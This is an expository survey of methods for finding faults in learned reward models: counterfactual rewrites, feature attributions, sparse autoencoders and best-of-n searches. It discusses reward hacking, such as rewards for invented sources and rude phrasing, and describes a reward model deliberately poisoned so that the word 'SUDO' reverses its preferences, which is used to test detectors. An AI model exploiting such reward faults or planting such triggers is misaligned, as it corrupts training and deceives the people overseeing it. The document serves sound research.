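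In one of their examples, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the higher-scored response recommends revising bonding types and practising with a friend. Making this advice vaguer lowers its score, but not below that of the other response. Changing it to recommend copying from the friend reverses the preference. The researchers call the edit that reverses the preference a counterfactual and the one that doesn't a semifactual. They calculate each attribute's flip rate, the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the preference.

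Flip rates can show how reward models differ. Jiang and colleagues compared three small reward models, only one of which had been trained on a harmlessness dataset. On that dataset, the model trained on it was most sensitive to edits about harmful, sensitive or evasive content, while the other two had different patterns.

A flip rate doesn't measure the size of an edit's effect. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 reverses a preference with a gap of 0.5 but not one with a gap of 3. Sign errors can also go unnoticed. If deliberately worsening the preferred response raises its score, the preference does not flip, so the edit counts as a semifactual, just like one that lowers the score slightly. A developer looking for sign errors therefore has to examine the change in score.

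Reading the edits showed that when a response contained a question like "What do you mean?", GPT-4o often made it less appropriate by inserting "the hell". The researchers collected 110 such pairs and tested five reward models on them. The models preferred the rude version in 15% to 75% of pairs, depending on the model. The lowest rate, 15%, came from the model that then ranked highest on RewardBench among those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Politeness was on the list of attributes, but testers would probably not have thought to try that phrase without reading the edits.

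*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read two scored responses and propose specific reasons for the difference, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it," instead of choosing from a fixed list. Another language model tests each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored one, which should lower its score. Proposals that pass both tests, according to the reward model's scores, become the preferred examples when the explainer is trained further with DPO.

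On 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals and 19% to 23% of attributes chosen from the earlier list of 15. About 25% would pass both if edits moved scores up or down at random. The trained explainers clearly do better than that, but most of their proposals still fail, so a developer should treat each one as a hypothesis to test.

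He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model to identify six behaviours that could raise scores without improving the answer. Three of these, padding, polished language and assertive wording, resemble attributes that other studies had tested. The other three are less obvious: repeating the user's details, adding topics nobody asked about, and giving precise-looking uncertainty ranges. In their example of the last behaviour, an answer about a model's expected accuracy adds that it has "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate, though the prompt gives no basis for that figure. A developer who tested only for a penalty on expressing doubt would not detect a reward for invented precision.

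He and colleagues then trained the three reward models to reject answers with these behaviours. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, from 70.2% to 78.7% and from 76.9% to 78.0%. Much of this gain came from having more data of any kind, since the targeted examples added only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points compared with the same amount of ordinary preference data.

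### Training on altered answers

Crome, a method from Google DeepMind, uses altered answers to train the reward model. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) assume that an answer's true quality depends only on a short list of causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance. They treat all other attributes, such as length or formatting, as spurious, meaning that these may correlate with quality in the data but don't cause it. A language model proposes the causal attributes, and nobody has to list the spurious ones.

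The training data then includes two new kinds of pairs. In causal pairs, a language model improves or worsens an answer along one causal attribute, and the better version is labelled as preferred. These pairs teach the reward model which attributes should matter, but they could also teach it to favour length, because a clearer answer may be longer.

Neutral pairs are meant to prevent this. The program takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. If neither answer addresses the new question, it should no longer matter which is clearer, but they still differ in length. The program labels the pair a tie, so training pushes the predicted preference towards 50% and discourages the reward model from using length alone. Finally, the program keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

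Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also consistently improved best-of-n sampling as the number of candidates grew. That is encouraging because a larger set is more likely to include an answer with a rare feature that the reward model wrongly favours. But these are overall results, and measuring treatment effects before and after training would test the sign and size of each attribute's effect more directly.

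Crome also depends on a complete list of causal attributes. If the language model omits one, no causal pair trains the reward model to score it highly, and the ties may train the reward model to ignore it. A tie can also be wrong. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even as an answer to a question about gardening, so they should not tie with a harmless answer. The large gain on safety suggests this problem is limited in practice. Training on altered answers can also overcorrect, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found for lists and agreement.

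### When a rewrite changes too much

A second rewrite doesn't cancel out every accidental change. One answer in RATE's sentiment test lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide. GPT-4o made it negative by changing "able" to "unable", which also made it false. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive and true again. The estimated effect of positive sentiment for this answer is therefore 0.070, but much of that is probably the effect of being true. The accidental change depends on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the method's first assumption. This answer accounts for more than a third of the total effect in the ten examples printed for that test.

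RewardExplainer has the same problem. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed reason for a higher score is that the response answers directly before giving context. To add this behaviour to a poor response, the language model inserted "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose by 2.7. But the original response had confusingly said that cattle have wings or the ability to fly, so the edit also made it clearer and more accurate. To remove the behaviour from a good response, the language model moved the answer to the end, and the score fell by 1.3. The drop is the better estimate of the effect of answering first, because that edit changed only the position of the answer.

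Automatic quality checks may miss such problems. Two language models, one of which had written the edits, gave the method's rewrites average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only the intended behaviour. He and colleagues present the cattle example as representative. A developer should therefore read a sample of pairs for each attribute, particularly those with the largest effects.

The results also depend on the editing instructions. "More helpful" might mean extra detail or a more direct answer, and each would give a different effect. In the study of contrastive explanations, Jiang and colleagues compared three versions of the editing instruction on the harmlessness dataset. With the same reward models, the share of comparisons in which both responses had a preference-reversing edit ranged from 49% to 68%. Some attributes also don't apply to every answer. When GPT-4o had to change the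 sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

Developers can check the rewriting by repeating it with a second language model. This is affordable, since Reber and colleagues spent about $60 rewriting and restoring 25,000 film reviews. If the two language models give different effects, the measurements reflect the rewriting as well as the reward model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rewriting is sound, because both language models may make the same mistakes.

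The test of film reviews with added typos suggests another check. The developer can correlate the attribute with something else in the test set, such as typos or formatting, and see whether the estimate changes. If it does, the accidental changes are not cancelling out.

### Opposite effects within one average

An average effect can have the right sign even if the reward model makes serious errors on some topics. Suppose the model in the earlier example subtracts 1 point for a false statement about history and adds 1 point for a false statement about medicine. If 90% of the test answers are about history and the rest are about medicine, the average effect is −0.8. A policy trained on this reward model would still learn to make false statements about medicine.

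Fein and colleagues found that the AllenAI model preferred a hedged wrong answer to a confident one on only 6% of mathematics questions, but on 63% of general knowledge questions with plausible wrong answers. The average over all four question sets, 26%, obscures this difference.

Developers should therefore report effects separately by topic and type of prompt. They should also look at individual answers, but rewriting adds noise to each one. If the attribute has no real effect on an answer, five independent rewrites will all raise its score about once in 32 tries, which would happen for about 31 of every 1,000 such answers. A cluster of positive effects in one topic is better evidence if it appears again in new answers.

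The choice of test answers matters for the same reason. An effect measured on online film reviews may not hold for the text a policy writes, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how these effects translate into a trained policy's behaviour. Using the policy's own responses is a better start, but the developer has to measure the effects again as training changes what the policy writes.

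## Reading the reward head and the features behind it

Testing a reward model with rewritten answers covers only the attributes and texts that a developer thought to try. A developer who has the model's weights can also look for sign errors inside it. In a model that scores text, the obvious place to look is the reward head, r = w·h + b, but the activations in h are unlabeled.

The sign of a weight in the reward head means nothing unless we know what its activation represents. Suppose an activation is 2 for some answer and its weight is +0.5, so it adds 1 to the score. A network with an activation of −2 and a weight of −0.5 gives the same score. If this holds for every answer, the two networks are the same reward model with opposite signs in the head. A concept such as politeness also tends to affect many of the 4,096 activations that feed the head in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

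The effect of a concept on the score doesn't depend on these accidents. If making a text more polite changes the activations by v, the score changes by w·v, and a developer needs to know the sign of that product. The difficulty is finding which activation changes correspond to which concepts.

### Regressing scores on labelled attributes

The simplest translation ignores the activations. A person or a language model labels many responses for the attributes of interest, and the developer fits a second linear model that predicts the reward from the labels:

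r = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + …

Here t₁ is 1 if a response has the first attribute and 0 otherwise, and α is a separate constant for each pair of responses. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much the score differs when only the first attribute differs, so a sign error appears as a coefficient with the wrong sign.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) call these coefficients feature imprints. They had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 attributes in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of chatbot conversations. They then compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained only on other tasks, such as summarisation, and one also trained on HH-RLHF. The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier version and +2.09 in the later one. The earlier version had a sign error, scoring harmful text 0.85 points higher than harmless text with otherwise identical labels. Yet it agreed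 with people's choices on 57% of the pairs, which alone would suggest a weak model rather than a reversed preference.

The coefficients also show the tradeoffs between features. In the later version, eloquence added 0.81 points, so writing a harmful response eloquently would offset about 39% of the penalty for harm.

Missing and correlated attributes distort these coefficients, as they distort the weights of a linear reward model. If nobody labelled apologies, for example, the harmlessness coefficient may include a reward for apologising. Revel and colleagues dropped any attribute when the others explained more than 80% of its variation. This makes the remaining coefficients more stable, but they may absorb the effects of the dropped attributes.

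The labels are also a weak point. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, so those two coefficients depend on the other 27%. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of the pairs that both versions got wrong. The human choices in the second group may be noisy, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a mistake. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, so a person should check a sample of the labels.

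### Separate heads for named qualities

Developers can also build the names into the model. ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, has 19 heads that read the same activations, each meant to score one quality, such as correctness or verbosity. A small additional network reads the prompt and sets a mixing weight for each head:

r = g₁(x)·s₁ + g₂(x)·s₂ + … + g₁₉(x)·s₁₉

where s₁ is the first head's score and g₁(x) its mixing weight for prompt x. Exchange rates between qualities therefore depend on the prompt. Suppose the mixing weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness on a request for party ideas, and the reverse on a mathematics question. One point of correctness then offsets a quarter of a point of helpfulness in the first case and four points in the second. A developer has to read the mixing weights on each kind of prompt that matters.

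These rates are meaningful only if each head measures the attribute it is labeled with. An independent audit in 2026 tested this by checking how often each head gave the higher score to the response people preferred. The table gives results for five heads.

| Head | 800 pairs from HH-RLHF | Pairs that differ mainly in the named quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 65% |
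| Coherence | 47% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 95% |

On HH-RLHF, every head in the table did worse than chance, but this is weak evidence of a fault. The labellers preferred some responses because they were less harmful, and a refusal can be less helpful than the rejected answer. For the second test, the auditor used HelpSteer2, a dataset where people rated each response on these five qualities from 0 to 4. The two responses in each pair differed by at least 2 points on the quality being tested and by at most 1 on the others. The verbosity and complexity heads passed this test, although only 35 pairs tested complexity. The other three heads were right only about two thirds of the time.

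The helpfulness and correctness heads also ranked responses almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94, so shifting weight from one to the other would barely change which ordinary responses score highest. The heads' weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so most of the overlap between heads seems to come from the activations. Helpful answers are usually correct, so the two scores rise together. The scores could still diverge on unusual text, such as a policy's confident but false answers, and testing on ordinary responses would not show which head dominates in those cases.

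*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) raises two more objections to named heads. Ratings on many qualities cost much more to collect than simple comparisons, and each head is still a list of weights on unnamed activations. A developer who finds that the safety head scores a dangerous answer highly can't see what in the answer caused the high score.

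### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder searches for meaningful directions without being given a list of them. Its encoder converts the activations into a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any one text. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

where z₁ is the strength of the first feature, d₁ is its direction, and c is a constant. Training minimises the error in this reconstruction while keeping most features at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then respond to one recognisable thing. Putting the reconstruction into the reward head gives

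r ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + constant

so each feature has a signed weight, w·d. A developer can compute all these weights without running the model on any text, as Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, points out. The formula is only approximate because the reconstruction loses information. It also applies only to the activations that feed the head, because later layers would transform an earlier layer's features in complicated ways.

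Zhang and colleagues built a reward model, SARM, that avoids both problems. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all later layers, and attached the reward head directly to the features. The score is therefore exactly the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. After training on 80,000 comparisons, the larger SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional model, so making features readable need not reduce accuracy.

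GPT-4o named the features by reading texts that activated them. The published weights have sensible signs, negative for harmful advice (−0.00088) and derogatory language (−0.00083) and positive for calculations and programming (+0.00080) and ethical considerations (+0.00071). The names are less reliable than the weights. The feature named for ethical considerations was also active on a stock closing line that invites further questions, and the one named for derogatory language was active on advice to live frugally and move house often. A developer who read only the names could approve a weight that also rewards answers for ending with a stock closing line.

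An invented example shows how to use such weights. An answer to a medical question has these features:

| Feature | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 2.0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Explains each step | 1.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Repeats itself | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Cites a source that doesn't exist | 1.6 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Insults the reader | 0.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Score | | | 2.3 |

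The weight on invented sources should be negative. The same answer would score 1.5 without the invented source, so the model predicts that people will prefer the version that includes it 69% of the time.

The list of weights also includes features that are inactive in this answer, such as insults. A developer can therefore find a wrong sign on a feature that is never active in the test set, an error that test accuracy cannot detect. But each feature needs a count of informative pairs, just as each named attribute does.

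Real models contain similar faults. In a preference model built on GPT-J, an older open language model, one feature lowered the score when the phrase "I don't know" appeared. Removing that feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The penalty has the wrong sign whenever the honest answer is that nobody knows. Other features lowered the score for web addresses or raised it when an assistant thanked the user and added "No problem!"

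### The test a reading has to pass

A reading of a model predicts how the score will change when a feature or the text changes. If a feature for invented sources adds 0.8 to a score, removing it should lower the score by 0.8. A reading should pass two tests. The developer can set the feature to zero inside the network, which tests whether the score depends on it, and delete the invented citation from the text, which tests whether the feature represents what its name suggests.

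If the score falls only to 2.2 when the developer deletes the citation, the feature's name may be wrong, or another feature may have replaced most of the lost reward. If the score does fall to 1.5, the developer should replace the invented source with a real one. If the score then returns to 2.3, the feature probably responds to any citation. In that case, the fault is that the model doesn't distinguish real sources from invented ones, and reversing the weight would also penalise citations of real sources.

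In a model like SARM, the internal test can't fail, because the score is the sum of the contributions. In a more informative test, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores for the preferred responses to safety questions rose clearly, while all other scores, including those of the rejected responses to the same questions, barely changed. The feature therefore distinguished safe from unsafe responses in new data. The experiment did not test whether making a safe response dangerous would switch the feature off.

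Nadaf's concept directions show why an internal test is not enough. Each direction is the difference in activations between texts that contrast in one concept, such as hedged and unhedged answers. In an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, all six directions raised the score, including those for confidence and hedging, which are near opposites. When Nadaf added increasing amounts of each direction to the activations, the score rose linearly. But every slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the direction's alignment with the head. If the directions were added close to the head, simple arithmetic would produce this pattern whatever concepts they represented, so the linear increase is little evidence that the directions are labeled correctly.

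Changing the text gave the opposite result for the same model. Longer, more confident and more sycophantic answers scored lower, although the directions for verbosity, confidence and agreement had all raised the score. Each test used only two or three pairs, too few to show which reading is correct. The contrasting texts may share some other difference, such as fluency, that all six directions reflect.

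Removing one feature may also fail to fix a fault, because other features can have the same effect. In the GPT-J preference model, the phrases "Thank you" and "No problem!" raised an answer's score, and four features responded to them. Removing all four lowered the score, but often left it above that of the same answer without the phrases.

A feature can be a good indicator of an error without causing much of it. In experiments reported in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers reworded pairs of responses until a reward model reversed its correct ranking. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a classifier using sparse features distinguished reworded pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy for a newer Skywork model, compared with 50.9%, about chance, for the same classifier using raw activations. Yet suppressing the features whose strength had risen most restored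 the correct ranking in only 29.5% of the reworded pairs, and it reversed 14.2% of the unaltered pairs that the model had ranked correctly. The researchers had selected these features without considering their signed effect on the score. Some of the reversals in unaltered pairs may also come from replacing the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses meaningful features. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 256 feature directions, half more often active in preferred responses and half in rejected ones. They measured how far each response's activations pointed along these directions and gave the results to a small neural network, which served as the reward head. It was 94.4% accurate on a safety dataset, compared with 93.0% when it used random directions, so most of the information was evidently available from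 almost any set of directions. Features in SparseRM also have no single sign to read, because the head is a neural network and one feature's effect can depend on the others.

### Tracing a score through the layers

The reward can also be split by where it arises in the network. Each layer of a language model adds the outputs of two components to a running total. One is attention, which brings in information from other words, and the other is an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Because the head is linear, the score is a sum of their contributions:

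r = w·(initial total) + Σ (w·attention output + w·MLP output) + b

where the sum runs over all layers. Nadaf treats the final normalisation step as part of the head, which makes the split exact. A model with 32 layers has 65 such contributions and a constant. One can also apply the head to the running total after each layer to see when the preferred response pulls ahead. In the Skywork model, the gap typically reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, this happened at 64% to 78%, with much more variation between pairs.

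The contributions seemed to identify which components the reward came from. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every quality that Nadaf examined, in both models. To check whether the contributions were a reliable guide, Nadaf replaced one component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one, reran the rest of the model, and recorded how much the score changed. The table shows the components with the largest values for one pair about helpfulness in the Skywork model.

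| Measure | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | Last MLP, 5.6 | Second-to-last MLP, 1.9 | Third-to-last MLP, 0.9 |
| Effect of replacing the output | First MLP, 30.3 | Second MLP, 11.5 | First attention component, 6.1 |

Across three pairs, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The exact values are uncertain with so few pairs, but none of the six correlations was above 0.13. A large contribution is therefore poor evidence that a component causes the score. Late components may only add up what earlier ones computed, and other components may compensate if one changes.

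The replacement test also has a weakness. Replacing the first MLP's output changed the score by 30 points, although the average gap between preferred and rejected responses about helpfulness was 6.4. The two responses have different words in the same positions, so the replacement probably scrambled the text's representation instead of making it more like the rejected response. Nadaf's software can flag replacements that push the activations far outside their normal range.

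Tracing can help a developer decide which layer to examine, but neither measure identifies concepts, so finding a reward for flattery still requires labelled features or altered text. Computing the contributions takes about 10 seconds per pair on one high-end GPU, while testing all 64 components takes about 30 minutes.

### Gradient maps and reward trees

When the inputs have names, as in driving and robotics, a developer can measure each one's effect with the gradient ∂r/∂x, the reward's slope in input x. In a neural model, the gradient's sign can differ between outcomes, so the developer should compute it at many outcomes and plot where it is positive and where it is negative. For the feeding robot, a plot that included positions behind the person's head would have shown the reward still rising there.

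Gradients describe only small changes. If a reward falls by 10 at the first collision and stays flat afterwards, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though the first collision matters a lot. A dominance test avoids this problem by comparing no collisions with one.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied gradient maps to rewards learned from images. In one task, an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners of a small grid. They trained the reward model directly on the true rewards, so there were no labelling errors, and its output matched those rewards closely. To compute the reward properly, the model had to find the goal in the image before the move and check whether the agent covered it in the image afterwards. The gradient map showed that the model's output barely depended on the earlier image.

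This suggested that the model had learned a shortcut, giving a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible after the move. The agent hides the goal by standing on it, so the shortcut gives the correct reward in ordinary play. The map showed only the size of each gradient, so the researchers built artificial images to test this. The reward was close to 1 when the goal was removed, even though the agent had reached nothing. It was close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent stood on one, and strongly negative when there were many goals.

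The shortcut did little harm even after the researchers put goals in both corners. Policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, because covering a goal still gave a higher reward than leaving both visible. Michaud and colleagues note that if the environment had an object that erased all goals, the policy would head for that object instead. The gradient map therefore doesn't show whether an odd reading is harmless or disastrous, because that depends on the environment.

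An alternative is to learn a reward function that people can read in full. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, used decision trees, which divide outcomes by simple rules such as "altitude below 50" and give every outcome in the same final group, or leaf, the same reward. Their program first estimates a total score for each flight from the comparisons. It then sets the reward of leaf l to

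r_l = Σ (g_i / T_i) · (share of the leaf's time steps that come from flight i)

where g_i is flight i's total score and T_i its length. The program adds the rules that most reduce the number of misordered comparisons, then removes those that help too little.

The tests used three simulated aircraft tasks with 1,000 comparisons each, labelled by a known reward function. The trees had about 20 leaves. Policies trained on them typically fell short of a policy trained on the true reward by 4% to 12% of the performance gap between that policy and random behaviour. Policies trained on neural reward models fell short by at most 1.4%.

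In return, the researchers could check every rule. In one task, the aircraft had to follow another at a distance of 20, keep it in view, and stay above an altitude of 50. The best tree had 17 leaves and learned the altitude limit correctly. But its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so distances of 5 and 20 received the same reward unless another attribute also differed. The tree also used attributes that don't appear in the true reward, such as how fast the distance was changing.

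One leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 away from the other aircraft. Bewley and colleagues traced it to a single time step in one of the best flights. The formula shares a flight's score equally among its time steps, so a bad moment in a good flight gets a high reward. This is small-scale confounding, and counting the time steps behind each leaf would reveal it. The researchers could also trace the low reward for flying too low to 49 comparisons, all favouring the flight that stayed higher.

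Trees need named attributes, so they can't replace a reward model that takes text as input. If a short list of attributes exists, a developer could fit a tree alongside a neural reward model and investigate cases where their outputs differ.

### A false sense of security

Michaud and colleagues warned in 2020 that their methods could give developers a "false sense of security", because the methods are not guaranteed to expose faults. Their experiments also showed that a large change in the reward need not change the policy much. In the video game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the reward much noisier, but a policy trained on the noisy reward earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 712 points and the one trained on the true reward earned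 1,746.

Later methods give far more specific readings. A gradient map marks pixels in one image, while SARM gives thousands of features signed weights that apply across all texts, and developers can test those features by changing them. The warning still applies, because developers can miss a wrong sign if its feature has a misleading name or if the concept is spread across many features. Some features are never named because too few texts activate them.

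A developer can judge how far to trust a clean result by planting a known fault in a copy of the reward model and checking whether the method finds it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a model of this kind, trained on poisoned data so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt reverses its preferences. On the harmlessness data, the classifier using sparse features recognised 92.7% of cases, and suppressing the suspect features restored the correct ranking in 95.1% of the reversed pairs. For reworded text, suppressing features in the same model restored only 35.4%. The methods worked much better on a fault with one distinct trigger than on one spread across ordinary wording. The classifier had also been trained on examples of the fault, which a developer looking for an unknown error wouldn't have.

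## Searching for bad outcomes that the model scores highly

The checks so far test only attributes that someone named or outcomes that someone collected, but policy training can find behaviour that no tester imagined and no labeller saw. A developer can search for such behaviour before deployment by optimising against the reward model and examining the results.

Suppose a car's reward model gives 3 points for arriving and, by chance, 0.01 points for each use of the horn, which should have a slightly negative weight. Drivers in the recorded trips used the horn at most five times, so the error adds at most 0.05 points to any of those trips, which moves a predicted preference from 50% to 51%. But a car that sounds its horn every second for 20 minutes earns 12 points, four times the reward for arriving. A dominance test would have caught this error only if someone had thought to test the horn.

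In order of cost, the developer can:

1. score every possible outcome and sort the list, if there are few enough;
2. draw n samples from an existing policy and keep the one with the highest score, for larger and larger n;
3. train a trial policy against the reward model in a simulator or another closed test setting;
4. ask people to judge the top-scoring results of these searches.

### Scoring every possible answer

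Listing every possible outcome is feasible for a reward with a few attributes. Six attributes with five levels each, for example, give 15,625 combinations. For text, it is feasible only if answers are extremely short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It tested ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, most of them near the top of RewardBench. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in the models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama 3.

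Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity", and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores were mostly for fragments of computer code. But its second-lowest score in the published list, −11.31, was for "homosexuals", below "raping" at −10.68. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that labellers rejected, which would be another case of confounding.

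The wording of the question also matters. Many tokens scored low on both "What is the best thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?", and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. A model that only ranked things from good to bad would have reversed the order of its answers between the two questions. In a search for answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. This suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group, which could teach a policy to avoid the subject. A developer who asked only the positive question could not distinguish this penalty from a judgement that the group is bad.

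More common words also tended to score higher. After the researchers controlled for whether a word was positive or negative, this effect was significant in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question but only two for the "best" question.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, a reward model agreed with the visitors' ranking on about 65% of pairs and with another reward model's on about 78%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but ArmoRM ranked "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first and another model ranked "Sports bra" first. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, but a gap this large is a good reason to test how the models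 score longer answers about Black people.

Some of these differences come from the base language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the search with 54 wordings. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The difference reappeared when the researchers trained reward models from both base models with identical data and settings, so the preference data can't explain it. Neither preference is a sign error, but a developer who changes the base model needs to repeat the search even if the data stay the same.

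There are too many longer answers to list, so Christian, Kirk and colleagues used gradients to choose which tokens to swap. One three-token answer, the word "LIFE" in capitals with formatting marks, scored 9.4 under the small Gemma-based model, twice the score of that model's best single token. Many of the highest-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical. A policy penalised for drifting from normal language may never write them, so it is unclear how much they affect a trained policy.

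### Taking the best of n samples

Best-of-n sampling searches among responses that a policy writes, and it needs no training. But it finds a fault only if at least one of the samples contains it. If a share δ of responses has some fault that the reward model scores above everything else, the chance of selecting one of these responses is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

| Share of responses with the fault | n = 16 | n = 256 | n = 4,096 |
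|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.4% |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a fault in the top fraction δ of scores stays practically invisible until the number of samples, n, is about 1/δ. Good results with 32 samples therefore don't guarantee good results with 1,000.

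A developer doesn't need new samples for every n. If a pool contains K responses to a prompt, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the average quality of the best of n is

Q(n) = Σ_j [C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n)] · q_j

where q_j is the true quality of the response in position j, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One pool therefore gives the whole curve up to n = K. People can also skip most of the pool. With 1,000 responses and n = 100, the top 30 carry about 96% of the weight.

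If true quality falls as n grows, the reward model is giving its highest scores to bad responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, so the developer should check several values of n.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can lower quality even if the reward model usually ranks correct answers higher. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. A correct answer then outscores a wrong one 67% of the time, and choosing the higher-scoring of two answers raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 59%. But scores above 5 are about 200 times as common among wrong answers, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is almost always wrong.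 *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives this effect for normally distributed scores when the scores of wrong answers vary enough.

Gui and colleagues looked for such declines in public data on 13 learned reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other reward models, selection lowered that share from the start, and the largest loss was 17.1 points.

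Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would benefit from a limit on n almost as well as the researchers' own measure of the top scores, so accuracy is more useful here than the driving examples might suggest. But these reward models were bad at judging code in general, and a pool of 32 responses is unlikely to contain a fault that occurs once in 10,000.

The size of the preference dataset gives a rough idea of how much optimisation a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the improvement in true reward grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. For best-of-n sampling, K is about log n − 1, so the gain should level off once n is of the same order as the number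 of comparisons relevant to a prompt. Going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million would raise the greatest possible gain by only about 40%. The formula fits their experiments well, but it describes average quality, so it can't rule out a rare, serious error.

### Choosing the trial policy

Sampling from existing policies would never find the car that sounds its horn 1,200 times, because none of them drives that way. Reinforcement learning can reach that behavior in small steps, since each extra use of the horn raises the reward.

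In many projects, developers have already trained a policy alongside the reward model. The policy produces outcomes, people compare them, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the cycle repeats. Good behaviour from this policy is weak evidence about the final reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze reward models learned this way and trained new policies on them from scratch. They call the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner.

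In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same. When the sampler trained for longer, it performed better, but the relearners performed worse. With 8 million training steps in total, nearly all the labelled clips showed good running, while with 1 million they covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the longer run had learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running but could not guide an untrained agent.

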